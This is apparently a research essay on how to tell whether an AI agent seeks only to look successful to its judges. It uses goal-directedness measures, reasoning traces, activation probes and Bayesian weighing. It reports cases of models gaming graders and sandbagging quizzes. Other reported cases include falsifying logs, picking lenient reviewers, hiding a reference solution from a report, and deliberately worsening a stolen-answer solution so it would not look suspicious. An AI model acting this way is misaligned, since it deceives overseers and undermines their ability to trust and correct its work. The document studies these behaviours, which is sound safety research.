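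By that standard, a model that always writes a summary with items ticked off wants to look thorough. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Bennett (1993) suggests a stricter rule, which he calls the unity condition. We may explain behaviour by a goal only if the goal unites episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. If an animal waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water, one rule linking a stimulus to a movement covers every case, so there is no reason to mention a desire for food. Another animal gets food in many ways, prompted by many different sights and smells. These episodes share only that each was likely to bring it food, so its behaviour meets the condition.

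A feature-copying agent reproduces particular features that were rewarded in training, whereas an appearance-seeking agent adapts its output to whoever is checking the work. The appearance-seeking agent might fill in a dashboard for one manager, tidy a log for another and prepare soothing answers for a third who phones. These outputs share no single cue or format, but each would probably lead that manager to conclude that the job was done.

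Bennett allows for mistakes, since an animal may snap at something that only resembles food. He asks whether the movement would have brought food in situations the animal perceives as similar. An agent that fakes figures on a dashboard nobody reads any more can therefore still be appearance-seeking if its situation resembles ones in which someone would have looked.

### Turning the stance into a number

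*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) formalises Dennett's idea as maximum entropy goal-directedness. A utility function U assigns a value to each outcome. A system is goal-directed towards U to the extent that we can predict its choices well by assuming it is optimising U.

The calculation needs a model of how something that pursues U would behave, and it shouldn't assume that only perfect agents have goals. For each level of success, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random behaviour that achieves it, which adds no assumptions beyond the goal and the level of competence. For a single choice, the probability of option d in situation s is then

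- π_β(d | s) = exp(β·E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β·E[U | d′, s]), summed over all the options d′

E[U | d, s] is the utility to expect from option d. The number β measures competence. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the best option becomes almost certain. If there are k options, the score is

- MEG_U = the maximum over β of the average of [log π_β(chosen option) − log(1/k)]

Suppose a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. Reaching the cheese has utility +1 and missing it −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is ln 2, which gives that choice a predicted probability of 80%. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then 0.8·ln 0.8 + 0.2·ln 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing would give ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.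 The score is zero for a goal that the system can't affect, and doubling every utility doesn't change the score.

Each goal is scored against chance rather than against other goals, so two goals can score equally high. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) instead proposes a ratio that measures how much more likely a pattern of behaviour is to come from choosing a random goal and pursuing it nearly optimally than from choosing the behaviour itself at random. This ratio also measures goal-directedness in general. Deciding between appearance-seeking and rival explanations requires comparing them with each other.

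### The look and the result, scored on the same choices

Suppose the retailer's agent does 100 jobs, with two ways to spend the last hour of each. In 80 jobs, the option that improves the result more also makes it look better, as was usual in training. In the other 20, one option improves the result and the other improves only how it looks. The agent takes the better option in 72 of the 80 jobs and the merely better-looking one in 16 of the 20. Under each hypothesis, a choice scores +1 if it is the predicted option and −1 if it is not.

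| Choices scored | "Optimises the look" | "Optimises the result" |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 jobs where look and result agree | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| All 100 jobs | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| The 20 jobs where they conflict, with a new β | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| The same 20 jobs, with β kept from the first 80 | 0.15 | −1.17 |

The first row is a tie no matter how many such jobs one adds. The third row is a tie because an agent that usually picks the worse result is as predictable as one that usually avoids it, and the formula can fit the former with a negative β. MacDermott and colleagues note this property and suggest a minus sign for agents that do worse than chance.

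Unlike their measure, the last row uses a β fixed in advance. The first 80 jobs showed that the agent takes its preferred option 90% of the time, and each hypothesis's predictions for the other 20 use that figure. "Optimises the result" predicts those 20 far worse than random guessing does.

It is harder to rule out the possibility that the agent has only learned a set of tricks. Suppose ten of the 20 conflicting jobs offer an exploit that worked in training. An agent with only tricks should choose appearance over real work in those ten and do real work in the other ten, again with 90% reliability. The agent instead chooses appearance in nine of the first ten and seven of the second. Appearance-seeking predicts 16 of the 20 choices correctly, and the set of tricks predicts 12. Each additional correct prediction multiplies the odds in favour of a hypothesis by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so the results favour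 appearance-seeking by 9⁴, or 6,561 to one. If the agent had chosen appearance in only three of the second ten, the results would have favoured the set of tricks by the same ratio.

Those odds assume the 20 choices are independent. If the ten jobs without a familiar exploit all involve the same new dashboard, they provide little more evidence than one job would.

### Where the measure needs help

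MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on which variables the researcher chooses. Any system that behaves predictably is perfectly goal-directed towards its own actions, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would reveal little. A test for appearance-seeking should therefore use what the judge concludes from the work as the outcome, rather than the number of ticks in the report.

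In another test of the measure, an agent had to reach a goal on a simple grid while avoiding a cliff. Enlarging the goal area lowered even a perfect agent's score, because more kinds of behaviour would have succeeded. Likewise, if a judge accepts nearly anything, satisfying the judge is little evidence that a model is trying to.

They prove that if a decision D affects a later outcome T only through an intermediate variable S, the system scores at least as high for S as for T, allowing any utility function over each. So if a grader's marks depend only on what the grader sees, an agent that wants marks will score at least as high for appearances as for marks. The measure can't separate reward-seeking from appearance-seeking unless it is applied to a case where the marks can rise without the work looking any better, such as the bug that lets a model overwrite its recorded reward.

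The score also describes behaviour only in the circumstances where it was measured. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a true goal might be one that still predicts behaviour when circumstances change, while a spurious goal only happened to coincide with the behaviour. They leave this to future work, but it is close to the criterion proposed here.

### Is the goal in the eye of the beholder?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that no such score is an objective measurement. On this view, a score indicates only how well a formal model fits the system, and several interpretations can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context.

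Some of their examples do little to undermine the formula. In a grid without any cheese, wandering about is as good a way of getting cheese as any other, and the formula gives zero. They object that zero is then also the highest available score, so every behaviour is equally directed towards cheese, but a zero can easily be read as an absence of evidence.

Their objection about granularity is more serious. For any goal, someone can describe a slightly more specific one that fits the behaviour just as well. A mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. The problem arises even in a toy world. In the cliff experiment, an agent built to reach any square in a wide goal area went to the nearest ones, so it looked more strongly directed towards those squares than towards the whole area. Similarly, an agent may seek to satisfy this manager, anyone who reads the dashboard, or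 anyone until the end of the month.

They also object that the formula treats everything around the agent as a passive environment. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to consider what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable. Judges also react to what the agent does. A manager the agent has fooled once will start checking the table, and a capable agent may allow for that.

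The best reply is that the score does describe a relation, but this doesn't make it subjective. Whether a key fits a lock is also a relation, and it depends on the shape of the lock. People choose which descriptions of a model to compare, but the model's behavior determines which description predicts its next 20 decisions.

Bennett proposes an answer to the granularity problem. Suppose a monkey cries when a leopard is nearby. It might want its companions to believe that there is a leopard, or merely to climb a tree. The test is to look at situations where knowing about the leopard would call for something other than climbing. If the monkey cries in those too, the first description is better. For the agent, a developer could give the dashboard a different reader or extend the job past the end of the month. Bennett and Dennett agree that when no possible situation separates two descriptions,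 there is no hidden fact about which is right. In that case, a developer loses nothing by leaving the choice open.

The objection is correct for a single score on a single set of tasks, and the reply doesn't help there. The reply also can't guarantee that the true description was among those compared. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures could be useful tools if their users state the assumptions behind them, but they prefer to observe how behaviour develops in realistic simulations, without assuming any goals. Someone still has to choose what to simulate, however, and the most informative simulations are those for which the rival descriptions predict different behaviour.

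### Stretching "it seeks to look good"

Dennett uses astrology as an example of a predictive strategy that fails. Its predictions sometimes come true by luck, and sometimes because they are so vague that almost any event can confirm them. The claim that a model "seeks to look good" can become just as vague if it can explain opposite behaviors, such as hiding a fault to look competent and admitting it to look candid, or writing a long report to look thorough and a short one to look efficient.

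When the late o3 checkpoint kept its promise and left its task undone, someone who attributes appearance-seeking to the model might be tempted to say that it had come to treat honesty as success. That explanation may be true, but nobody predicted it beforehand.

A prediction of appearance-seeking has to fix three things in advance:

- the judge, meaning the particular person or program whose verdict the model is supposed to want
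- the visible signs from which this judge will conclude that the work is done
- the cost, meaning what the model would sacrifice for those signs, such as the real result or the user's interests

It matters whether an agent sacrifices something to look good, because looking good often requires no sacrifice. An honest agent also formats its report neatly, but it wouldn't invent figures to complete a table.

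Suppose an agent has to count stock from photographs, some too blurred to use, for a manager who will read only a one-page table. The agent might invent the missing counts, report the gaps, stop and ask, or hand in a table with visible errors. Someone who can explain all four as ways of looking good should give each a probability of 25%. Someone with a definite hypothesis might give 70% to invented counts and 10% to each of the others. If the agent invents the counts, the odds of the definite hypothesis against the vague one are multiplied by 0.70/0.25 = 2.8. Five independent tasks with that result multiply the odds by 172 in total. Each time the agent reports the gaps instead, the odds are multiplied by 0.10/0.25 = 0.4. Writing down probabilities beforehand thus penalizes vagueness, whereas the author of a prediction in words alone can decide later what it meant.

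An explanation of a model's behavior should be judged by its length as well as its fit to the data. *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction* attributes to Dennett the idea that a pattern is real if it allows a shorter description of the data. A list of 40 exploits can fit a model's past cheating as well as "it does whatever this judge will accept", but the list needs a new entry for each new kind of cheating.

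### Choosing the judge

In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Mia Taylor and colleagues collected over a thousand examples of an assistant gaming the way its work would be graded on short, harmless tasks, such as writing a poem or a simple function. They trained four models, two versions of GPT-4.1 and two of Qwen3, to imitate these answers. The models then gamed scores in new settings, a result that isn't obviously predictable from a list of exploits. They preferred less knowledgeable graders when they could choose who would grade them, and when they could write their own reward functions, they wrote ones that gave them the maximum.

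GPT-4.1 also gave disturbing answers unrelated to grading, including fantasies about setting up a dictatorship. Appearance-seeking doesn't predict these answers, since they would look bad to nearly any judge. They suggest that at least this model had partly learned to act like a bad character, which might also pick a weak grader. The models also learned by imitating examples that made the grading explicit, so the result shows how far behavior learned this way can generalize, but is weaker evidence about what reinforcement learning teaches.

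Letting a model choose its grader is still a more informative test than giving it another task with a faulty check. A model can pass a faulty check by using a familiar exploit or by following the instructions too literally. It chooses a grader before doing any work, and the choice alone doesn't make any output look better. Choosing a less expert grader helps only if the model expects its work to fall short and expects that grader not to notice. A model trying to do the job well would have a reason to choose the expert, whose comments might improve the work.

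A test should vary the reviewer's ignorance and generosity separately. Suppose an agent expects to fail at a job and can choose who reviews it: a strict expert, an expert who sees every fault but gives full marks anyway, or a novice who gives full marks because he can't see the faults.

| Agent | Likely choice |
|---|---|
| Mistaken | No preference, since it doesn't expect to fail |
| Feature-copying | No preference |
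| Trick-using | No preference, unless it has a trick that suits one reviewer |
| Reward-seeking | The generous expert or the novice |
| Appearance-seeking | The novice |

The generous expert satisfies an agent that wants high marks, but not one that wants its work to look successful. If the agent can easily do the job well, it should stop preferring the novice. If it still prefers the novice, it may have learned only to pick whichever grader sounds weakest.

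Greenblatt's models came close to this in ordinary use when they gave their own AI reviewers soft instructions, though a model might do so just because it writes most requests politely. One could check by predicting that the same model will give stricter instructions when it requests a review of another agent's work, then testing that prediction.

### A forecast due in April 2027

In his April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt predicted how the behaviour he described would change. He gave about a 70% chance that it would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer among the top few obstacles to a model's usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. He was more confident that models would stop quitting early for no good reason than that they would stop overselling their work.

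He also specified that the tasks must be as hard for the new models as his were for the old ones, about as hard to check, similarly autonomous, and equally far from what Anthropic was aiming at. Difficulty has to be matched because a fixed set of tasks gets easier as models improve, and he finds misalignment more common near the limit of what a model can do.

He thought similar problems would very likely persist on very hard-to-check work, meaning tasks where experts often disagree, programs can't verify the result, and checking may not be much easier than doing the work. With less confidence, he expected subtler versions even on tasks like his own. That leaves room for argument, because people could disagree about whether a faint tendency to oversell counts as "virtually eliminated" or as the subtler version.

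A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Greatly reduced, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Virtually eliminated, 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

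The second forecast is a weak test whichever way it turns out. If the first proves accurate, it would suggest that Greenblatt is a good judge of how fast companies fix things, but it would be little evidence about whether models are appearance-seeking. Even his prediction about hard-to-check work also follows from ordinary proxy error, because graders will keep making mistakes on that work.

Six months later, the evidence is mixed and mostly indirect. In the tests by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 still often claimed to have completed a review when it had left files unread, on work far easier to check than Greenblatt's. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that cheating on hard tasks was still common in June, though in another company's model. Anthropic reports that biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify its actions, has generally decreased across its released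 models, but also that its pre-release audits gave no warning of serious cases in Claude Mythos 5. None of these studies compares old and new models on Greenblatt's kind of work.

Someone could do that in April 2027. They would give the newest model jobs as far beyond what it handles well as the asynchronous conversion was for Opus 4.5, and mix its reports with old ones from Opus 4.5. People who know neither the forecast nor which model wrote which report would then compare each report with the work it describes. To learn about the disposition as well, the organisers could assign half the jobs to a kind of reviewer the model is unlikely to have encountered in training, and publish beforehand what each rival explanation predicts for that half.

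## What the model's reasoning and internal states can show

Advance predictions test a description of a model from the outside. Researchers can also read the reasoning that many models write before they act, and examine a model's activations, the numbers that the network computes at each layer. If the retailer's agent wrote "the records are still missing, but she only reads the dashboard" and then filled in the dashboard, an honest mistake could hardly explain its behavior. Most of the evidence researchers have found in real models is less explicit.

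### Metagaming in o3

In tabletop games, metagaming means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move within it. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026), Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya apply the word to AI models, defining it as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario's narrative, whether the model is in training, in a test or in use.

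In one scenario, a model fills in a private survey about possible upgrades and must then send a copy to a safety board, which will deny the upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. A late checkpoint of o3 reasoned that the board couldn't check the copy, then considered that a "hidden evaluation" might compare the two sets of answers. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is narrower than metagaming, because a model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test. A model that metagames can also be wrong about what earns reward.

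The researchers followed o3 through part of its capability training, before any safety training. On alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of answers in which o3 wrote that it might be in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%. This share stayed at zero on capability evaluations, but metagaming in the wider sense rose on both kinds. In a scenario about falsifying logs, metagaming rose while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning doesn't explain why the model mentioned graders more often.

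The increase also depended on incentives. In one scenario, the model learned that a high score on a quiz would block its deployment, and it reasoned about the evaluation more as training went on. When the researchers told it that a low score would block deployment, this reasoning did not increase. If the reasoning were only a verbal habit triggered by the word "evaluation", it should have increased in both versions.

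However, the model's reasoning changed more than its actions did. In the survey scenario, its reasoning mentioned oversight more and more, but its rate of misaligned actions ended close to where it started. The effects of OpenAI's later safety training also varied widely between scenarios.

| Scenario | Metagaming, late checkpoint | Metagaming, released o3 | Misaligned actions, late checkpoint | Misaligned actions, released o3 |
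|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | not given | not given |
| Falsifying logs | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |

The researchers couldn't yet tell whether the model had stopped falsifying logs because it had become more honest, or whether it had learned not to write down its thoughts about graders. In samples of ordinary use, they confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

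OpenAI doesn't treat metagaming as harmful in itself. The researchers found no sign of a generally malicious character in the o3 checkpoints, and successful reward hacking stayed very rare during this part of training. They study metagaming because a model needs it to evade monitoring, and because good behaviour that depends on it might stop when the model thinks it isn't being observed.

### Four readings of a sentence about reward

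In the survey scenario, the late checkpoint wrote that it had to choose its answer to "maximize final reward". A sentence like this can be read in at least four ways, which lead to different expectations.

| Reading | What the sentence amounts to | What one would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Loose language | "Reward" stands for doing the task well | The model does the task properly even where a grader wouldn't notice the difference |
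| Pattern from pretraining | The model has read a lot about how AI systems are trained and continues in the same vein | Deleting the sentence doesn't change the action |
| Means to another end | The model wants reward in order to avoid modification, for example | It stops pursuing reward once that no longer helps |
| End in itself | The model wants the reward | It pursues reward even when nothing else depends on it |

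Loose language can also hide appearance-seeking, since a model might say "reward" when it means that its work will pass inspection. The late checkpoint used "reward", "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably, and came to call whatever was overseeing it "watchers" or a "scoreboard".

Researchers can test whether a sentence in a model's reasoning affects its action by changing the sentence, or the facts it refers to, and seeing whether the action changes. In earlier work on the released o3, this method showed that remarks such as "This looks like a test of alignment" affected how often the model misbehaved. The late checkpoint's reasoning was harder to interpret. In the quiz scenario, it sometimes concluded that the test called for it to show cunning by failing on purpose, and then did so. Varying the scenario didn't clearly confirm that this reasoning was why it failed. One of the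 researchers has said that such reasoning is often compatible with many mutually exclusive explanations of the model's action.

Reasoning about the grader can also be missing from the text. Højmark and colleagues gave two o3 checkpoints tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. The checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took the action that suited the grader in 39–42%. By these counts, they took that action without mentioning the grader in at least 7% of transcripts.

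### Is there a narrative to step outside?

The writer nostalgebraist, who thinks Claude Opus oversells its work by reflex, objects to the definition of metagaming. On this view, any capable model will consider where a piece of text came from, and thinking about the author's purpose is part of understanding the request. The author of a scenario knows which facts belong to its narrative, but the model sees only the words. A model that tried to keep its thoughts within the narrative would have to work out what the author counts as outside it, which might also be metagaming.

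One of the published transcripts illustrates this objection well. It uses a question from a set about models' awareness of their own situation. The model must say whether that question is part of how developers oversee it, and no model could answer that without thinking about oversight.

One of the researchers replied that the transcript was meant to show how tangled the reasoning can become. He accepted that the concept is loose and pointed to clearer cases. In one, the late checkpoint had been told not to write code to help with its calculations. It considered doing so in its private reasoning, then decided to obey because someone might inspect that reasoning, though the task hadn't mentioned any inspection.

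The objection is a good reason not to treat a single metagaming rate as a measure of how badly a model behaves. It is a weaker objection to the finding that the rate rose, because the researchers applied the same loose definition to every checkpoint. And nostalgebraist accepts that some models adapt to what they believe a grader wants, which is what matters for attributing a disposition.

### Reasoning about how the work will look

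Some written reasoning comes closer to appearance-seeking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on the company's pre-release tests of the model, gives three examples from early in the model's training. The tasks included no statement that anyone would grade the work.

In one example, a user wanted a promotional post for a business, with hashtags in the signature and not in the body. The model reasoned about what a grader would check and listed a discount code, a link and the absence of hashtags. In another, it could define a web-analytics query in two equivalent ways and chose the one it thought more defensible to the grader. In the third, the user asked it to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the grader's clock might be running behind and considered how to satisfy the grader, without asking the user about the date.

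Anthropic finds these examples concerning because they imply that the model, at that stage, saw itself as putting apparent success ahead of real success. That inference seems too strong for the first two. The list of checks for the post closely matched the user's instructions, and a careful contractor might draw up the same list. The third example is better evidence because the model set out to satisfy an imagined grader instead of asking a question that the user needed to hear.

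Højmark and colleagues quote an even clearer incident from another Anthropic report. A Claude Mythos model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It submitted a deliberately worsened solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model gave up some of its score to avoid suspicion, which fits appearance-seeking better than a desire for the highest possible score. But this is only one incident, and a model that cheated to get a high score would also have reason to avoid suspicion, so that it could keep the score.

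Anthropic saw no clear cases of this kind of overt reasoning in the finished Opus 4.8. The model also left out important failures far less often than earlier Claude models when summarising a coding job that had partly failed, doing so 3.7% of the time. The concern with graders may have faded during training, or it may have persisted without appearing in the model's written reasoning.

### Unspoken thoughts about graders

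Anthropic uses a natural language autoencoder to look for reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Part of the autoencoder translates an activation into a short English description. The company sampled tens of thousands of episodes from across Opus 4.8's reinforcement learning and translated the activations at 50 random tokens in each. A Claude model then judged whether each description reflected reasoning about a grader. In around 5% of the episodes, it found such reasoning although neither the prompt nor the model's own text mentioned grading. In 0.5% of all episodes, including those where the prompt did mention grading, the model seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader.

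Anthropic calls these results preliminary and doesn't trust the exact rates. Some arithmetic shows how far off they could be in either direction. If descriptions of a grader appear at a share p of tokens, independently of each other, the chance that 50 samples include at least one is

- 1 − (1 − p)^50

If p is 1%, the chance is about 39%, so the method would miss most of the episodes in which the model briefly thought about its grader. If the model never thought about a grader, but the translation and the judge together made one false detection per thousand descriptions, about 4.9% of episodes (1 − 0.999^50) would be flagged. Other early experiments give Anthropic some confidence that the detections aren't just errors of this kind.

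The judge was also a Claude model. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* raises this as a general problem with Anthropic's assessment, since evaluators from the same family as the model they examine may agree with each other only because they share assumptions.

A larger study followed in June. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights but have different safeguards, compares coding tasks from training that the company classed as having a high or low risk of a model exploiting an AI grader. Signs of unspoken grader awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk tasks, and signs of exploitative awareness appeared almost only there. A rate of false detections that was constant across both groups couldn't produce this difference. Awareness in the high-risk tasks also increased over training. Anthropic studied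 another version of the model and warns that the released one could behave quite differently.

The researchers checked the translations with a simpler tool. Let h be the model's activation at the end of a sentence. They subtracted one activation from another to get a direction associated with grading:

- v = h(a sentence about an assistant whose code will be graded for correctness in training) − h(a sentence about an assistant writing code)

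The more closely an activation from a real episode lines up with v, the more strongly the model seems to represent a grader. Activations from the high-risk tasks lined up with several such directions more closely than activations from the low-risk tasks did. Among the high-risk episodes, activations lined up more closely when the translations had mentioned a grader. The two methods therefore gave consistent results, but a third method, which breaks activations into many separate features, did not find grader awareness.

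### What the translations suggest about false reports

Individual transcripts show what this kind of evidence could add to the dispute about misleading reports. In one, Mythos 5 found a finished reference solution in its project's history, which nothing forbade it from using. The model matched its work to the reference, called this good engineering in its reasoning, and left the reference out of its report. A text translation of one of the model's activations described reasoning that "must appear as 'good engineering practice'". If the translation is accurate, the model was representing the difference between its actual reason and the one it gave.

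Other translations suggest different causes. When a user asked the model to search a collection of papers exhaustively, it made one search, said that no relevant papers existed and stopped. Its activations translated as worry about running out of tokens, although a counter showed 2.43 million left. The false report seems to have come from this mistaken worry, and there was no visible sign that a grader was involved. Greenblatt's models also tended to leave work unfinished as they approached the limit of their context window, so a similar worry may have contributed there.

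In a third transcript, the model described in detail an image that had been replaced by a placeholder, and translations of its activations repeatedly referred to fabrication. This is evidence against an honest mistake, but it doesn't show whether the model was trying to satisfy anyone or just had a habit of answering questions about images. Anthropic warns that the translations can be wrong, and that even a correct one shows only that the model associates its situation with an idea, not that the model acts on that idea.

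### Why changing a representation is better evidence than finding one

Grader awareness is correlated with the high-risk tasks, and any link between it and how the model writes in those tasks is also a correlation. The model might write in a certain way because it represents a grader. But the wording of the tasks might cause both, or the model might start writing as people do in exams and represent a grader as a result. All three would produce the same correlation.

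Steering can separate them. Researchers leave the task as it is and change the activations while the model works, here by subtracting some of the grading direction:

- h′ = h − α·v

The number α sets the strength. If the writing changes, it must depend on something that lies along v.

Anthropic steered the model against three versions of the grading direction in the high-risk tasks and measured three habits in what it wrote to users: presenting minor decisions as judgement calls, advertising its own good conduct, and declaring that it had followed the instructions. All three became less common. The behaviour reward assigned by AI graders also fell, and the drop was largest with the direction that most specifically described exploiting an AI judge's taste in style. The researchers didn't measure other effects, but steering seemed to leave the content of the solutions largely unchanged. So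 the grader representation was helping to produce presentation that graders rewarded.

Steering can also do damage unrelated to graders, so it needs controls. In an earlier experiment on Opus 4.8, Anthropic suppressed directions associated with being tested, and the model deceived users and omitted important facts more often. But the steering also made its output worse in general. Suppressing meaningless directions, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it, mostly shifted behaviour the same way, but by less. If suppressing a grading direction cut a habit from 40% to 20% of answers, and suppressing a meaningless one cut it to 35%, only 15 of the 20 percentage points would be due to grading. In the June study, Anthropic kept the steering weak enough that the loss of quality was negligible.

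The grader representation isn't the only cause of these habits. When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the habits and the reward both declined, but measured grader awareness declined only modestly.

The steering result also doesn't show that the model works out what its grader will like. A feature-copying agent could have learned the rule "if this looks like graded work, declare that you followed the instructions". Suppressing its sense of being graded would remove the cue, so it would stop making the declaration. Anthropic has no direct evidence on whether grader awareness makes the model more inclined to exploit the criteria for success in general. It proposes an experiment that would steer the model towards grader awareness and look for an increase in exploitation.

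### Thinking about a grader while doing honest work

People who do good work often think about their judges. A translator considers what her editor will query, and a student who studies the marking scheme may learn the subject better for it. A programming agent that considers hidden tests has a reason to handle unusual inputs, which users want too. When instructions are ambiguous, asking what a reasonable grader would look for is a fair way to work out what the user meant. In most of the cases Anthropic found, the model represented only that a grader existed.

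A model's thoughts about the grader are evidence of appearance-seeking when they lead the model away from what the task needs. The thought "The grader may test negative numbers" should lead to better code, but "The grader can't see whether I ran the tests" is useful mainly to a model that is considering skipping them. The model might still notice this gap in the checking and run the tests anyway, so researchers also have to look at what it did.

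### The four agents from the inside

After the failed repair of the retailer's pipeline, any of the four agents could represent the manager as a judge. Researchers would learn more by replacing one belief about her with another than by suppressing the idea of a judge. Suppose they find a direction for "the manager reads the dashboard" and another for "the manager reads the error log". They subtract the first and add the second, leaving the prompt unchanged.

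| Agent | What its activations might encode | What it does after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | The repair worked, and the manager will read the report | Reports success as before |
| Feature-copying | This is graded work | Sends the same ticked-off list |
| Trick-using | The check compares the records with an expected number | Changes the expected number as before |
| Appearance-seeking | The repair failed, and the manager reads the dashboard | Tidies the log and leaves the dashboard alone |

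Finding a representation of a grader in an agent's activations is therefore not sufficient for calling the agent appearance-seeking. It isn't necessary either. An appearance-seeking agent must carry some information about its judge, or its output couldn't vary with the judge, but the available tools may not detect that information. One of Anthropic's three methods found nothing, and a monitor that read the model's written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes than the translations did. If an agent keeps adapting its false reports to each new judge, failing to find a grader in its activations is a poor reason to conclude that it isn't appearance-seeking.

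The swap tests whether the agent is sensitive to checking without relying on an announcement, which the agent might not believe. It would also change how an honest agent behaves, since that agent might put its note about the missing records in the log, where it now expects the manager to look. The researchers would therefore have to read the log and check whether the agent's entries were true.

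## Weighing the criteria together

Changing what the agent believes the manager reads is informative only if someone also checks whether the log's entries are true. The other criteria also depend on each other, because each rules out some explanations of a misleading report but not every alternative to appearance-seeking.

### What each criterion lets through

| Positive result | Rival that would also produce it | Criterion that would exclude the rival |
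|---|---|---|
| Consistency: false success on many kinds of task | A single habit that every grader rewarded | Sensitivity to checking: the habit stays the same when the manager checks something else |
| Sensitivity to checking: more overstatement where nobody will look | A learned rule to mention gaps only where someone has promised to look | Sensitivity to beliefs: the rule doesn't respond if the agent's beliefs about the judge change and nobody promises anything |
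| Sensitivity to beliefs: the agent does what it thinks graders reward | Reward-seeking | Predictive power: a reward-seeker has no reason to prefer a novice reviewer to a generous expert |
| Persistence: a new false sign of success after a repair | A set of tricks that includes a spare | Consistency: in an unfamiliar field, none of the tricks fits |
| Predictive power: the agent fakes success in new circumstances, as forecast | Literal pursuit of whatever target the instructions name | Sensitivity to checking: literal pursuit doesn't change if the target stays the same and the checker changes |
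| Internal evidence: the agent represents its grader as it works | Conscientious work by an agent that thinks about its reviewer | Sensitivity to checking: the unchecked work is as good as the checked work |

Sensitivity to checking rules out the rival explanation in half of the rows. A developer who has noticed something suspicious and can run only one experiment should probably announce a check on a randomly chosen part of the work.

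Passing two tests separately is weaker evidence than it looks, because each result could have a separate local cause. A habit of writing confident summaries could make an agent look consistent, and an unrelated learned rule about promised checks could make it look sensitive to checking. It is better to combine the tests, for example by randomising whether a check is announced in a field that is new to the agent.

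Written reasoning can mislead even when it is explicit. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded copies of GPT-OSS 20B, a small open-weight model, for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Some copies had first learned a set of rules that forbade helping with serious harm. After this training, both kinds of copy gave harmful answers about equally often. But in 92% of these cases the rule-trained copies first argued that their rules didn't apply, while the others did so in 34%. Someone who read only the reasoning might think the rule-trained copies were much more devious, when the difference came from their earlier training.

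### Combining findings with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule shows how several inconclusive findings can add up. If H is one of the four agents and E is a finding, then

- P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / Σ P(H′) × P(E | H′), summed over all four agents H′

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the retailer knows its agent is one of the four, but not which. It gives the mistaken agent a prior probability of 0.25, the feature-copying agent 0.40, the trick-using agent 0.25 and the appearance-seeking agent 0.10. It then makes three findings. An audit shows that the agent's faults are concentrated where checking is weak. When the agent gets a job in an unfamiliar field, it produces a new kind of false success. After the developer repairs the grader and closes the known exploits, the agent replaces an old false sign of success with another. The table gives the probability of each finding for each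 agent.

| Finding | Mistaken | Feature-copying | Trick-using | Appearance-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faults gather where checking is weak | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| New kind of false success in an unfamiliar field | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Substitution after the repair | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The mistaken agent gets 0.3 for the audit because honest errors also remain where they are hard to find. The feature-copying agent gets 0.05 for substitution because it has little to substitute.

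After the audit, the appearance-seeking agent's share is 0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08. The four shares add up to 0.44, so its new probability is 0.08/0.44, or about 0.18. Repeating the calculation for the other findings gives these results:

| Agent | Prior | After one finding | After two | After three | Third at half weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Feature-copying | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
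| Trick-using | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Appearance-seeking | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.59 |

After three findings that all favour appearance-seeking, there is still a 29% chance that the agent is something else. Nearly all of that is the probability that it is a trick-using agent, which has hardly changed from its prior. The findings mostly ruled out the mistaken and feature-copying agents. Another audit of the same kind would therefore be a poor use of money. The retailer should look for a test on which the two remaining candidates differ sharply, such as a check unlike any used in the agent's training.

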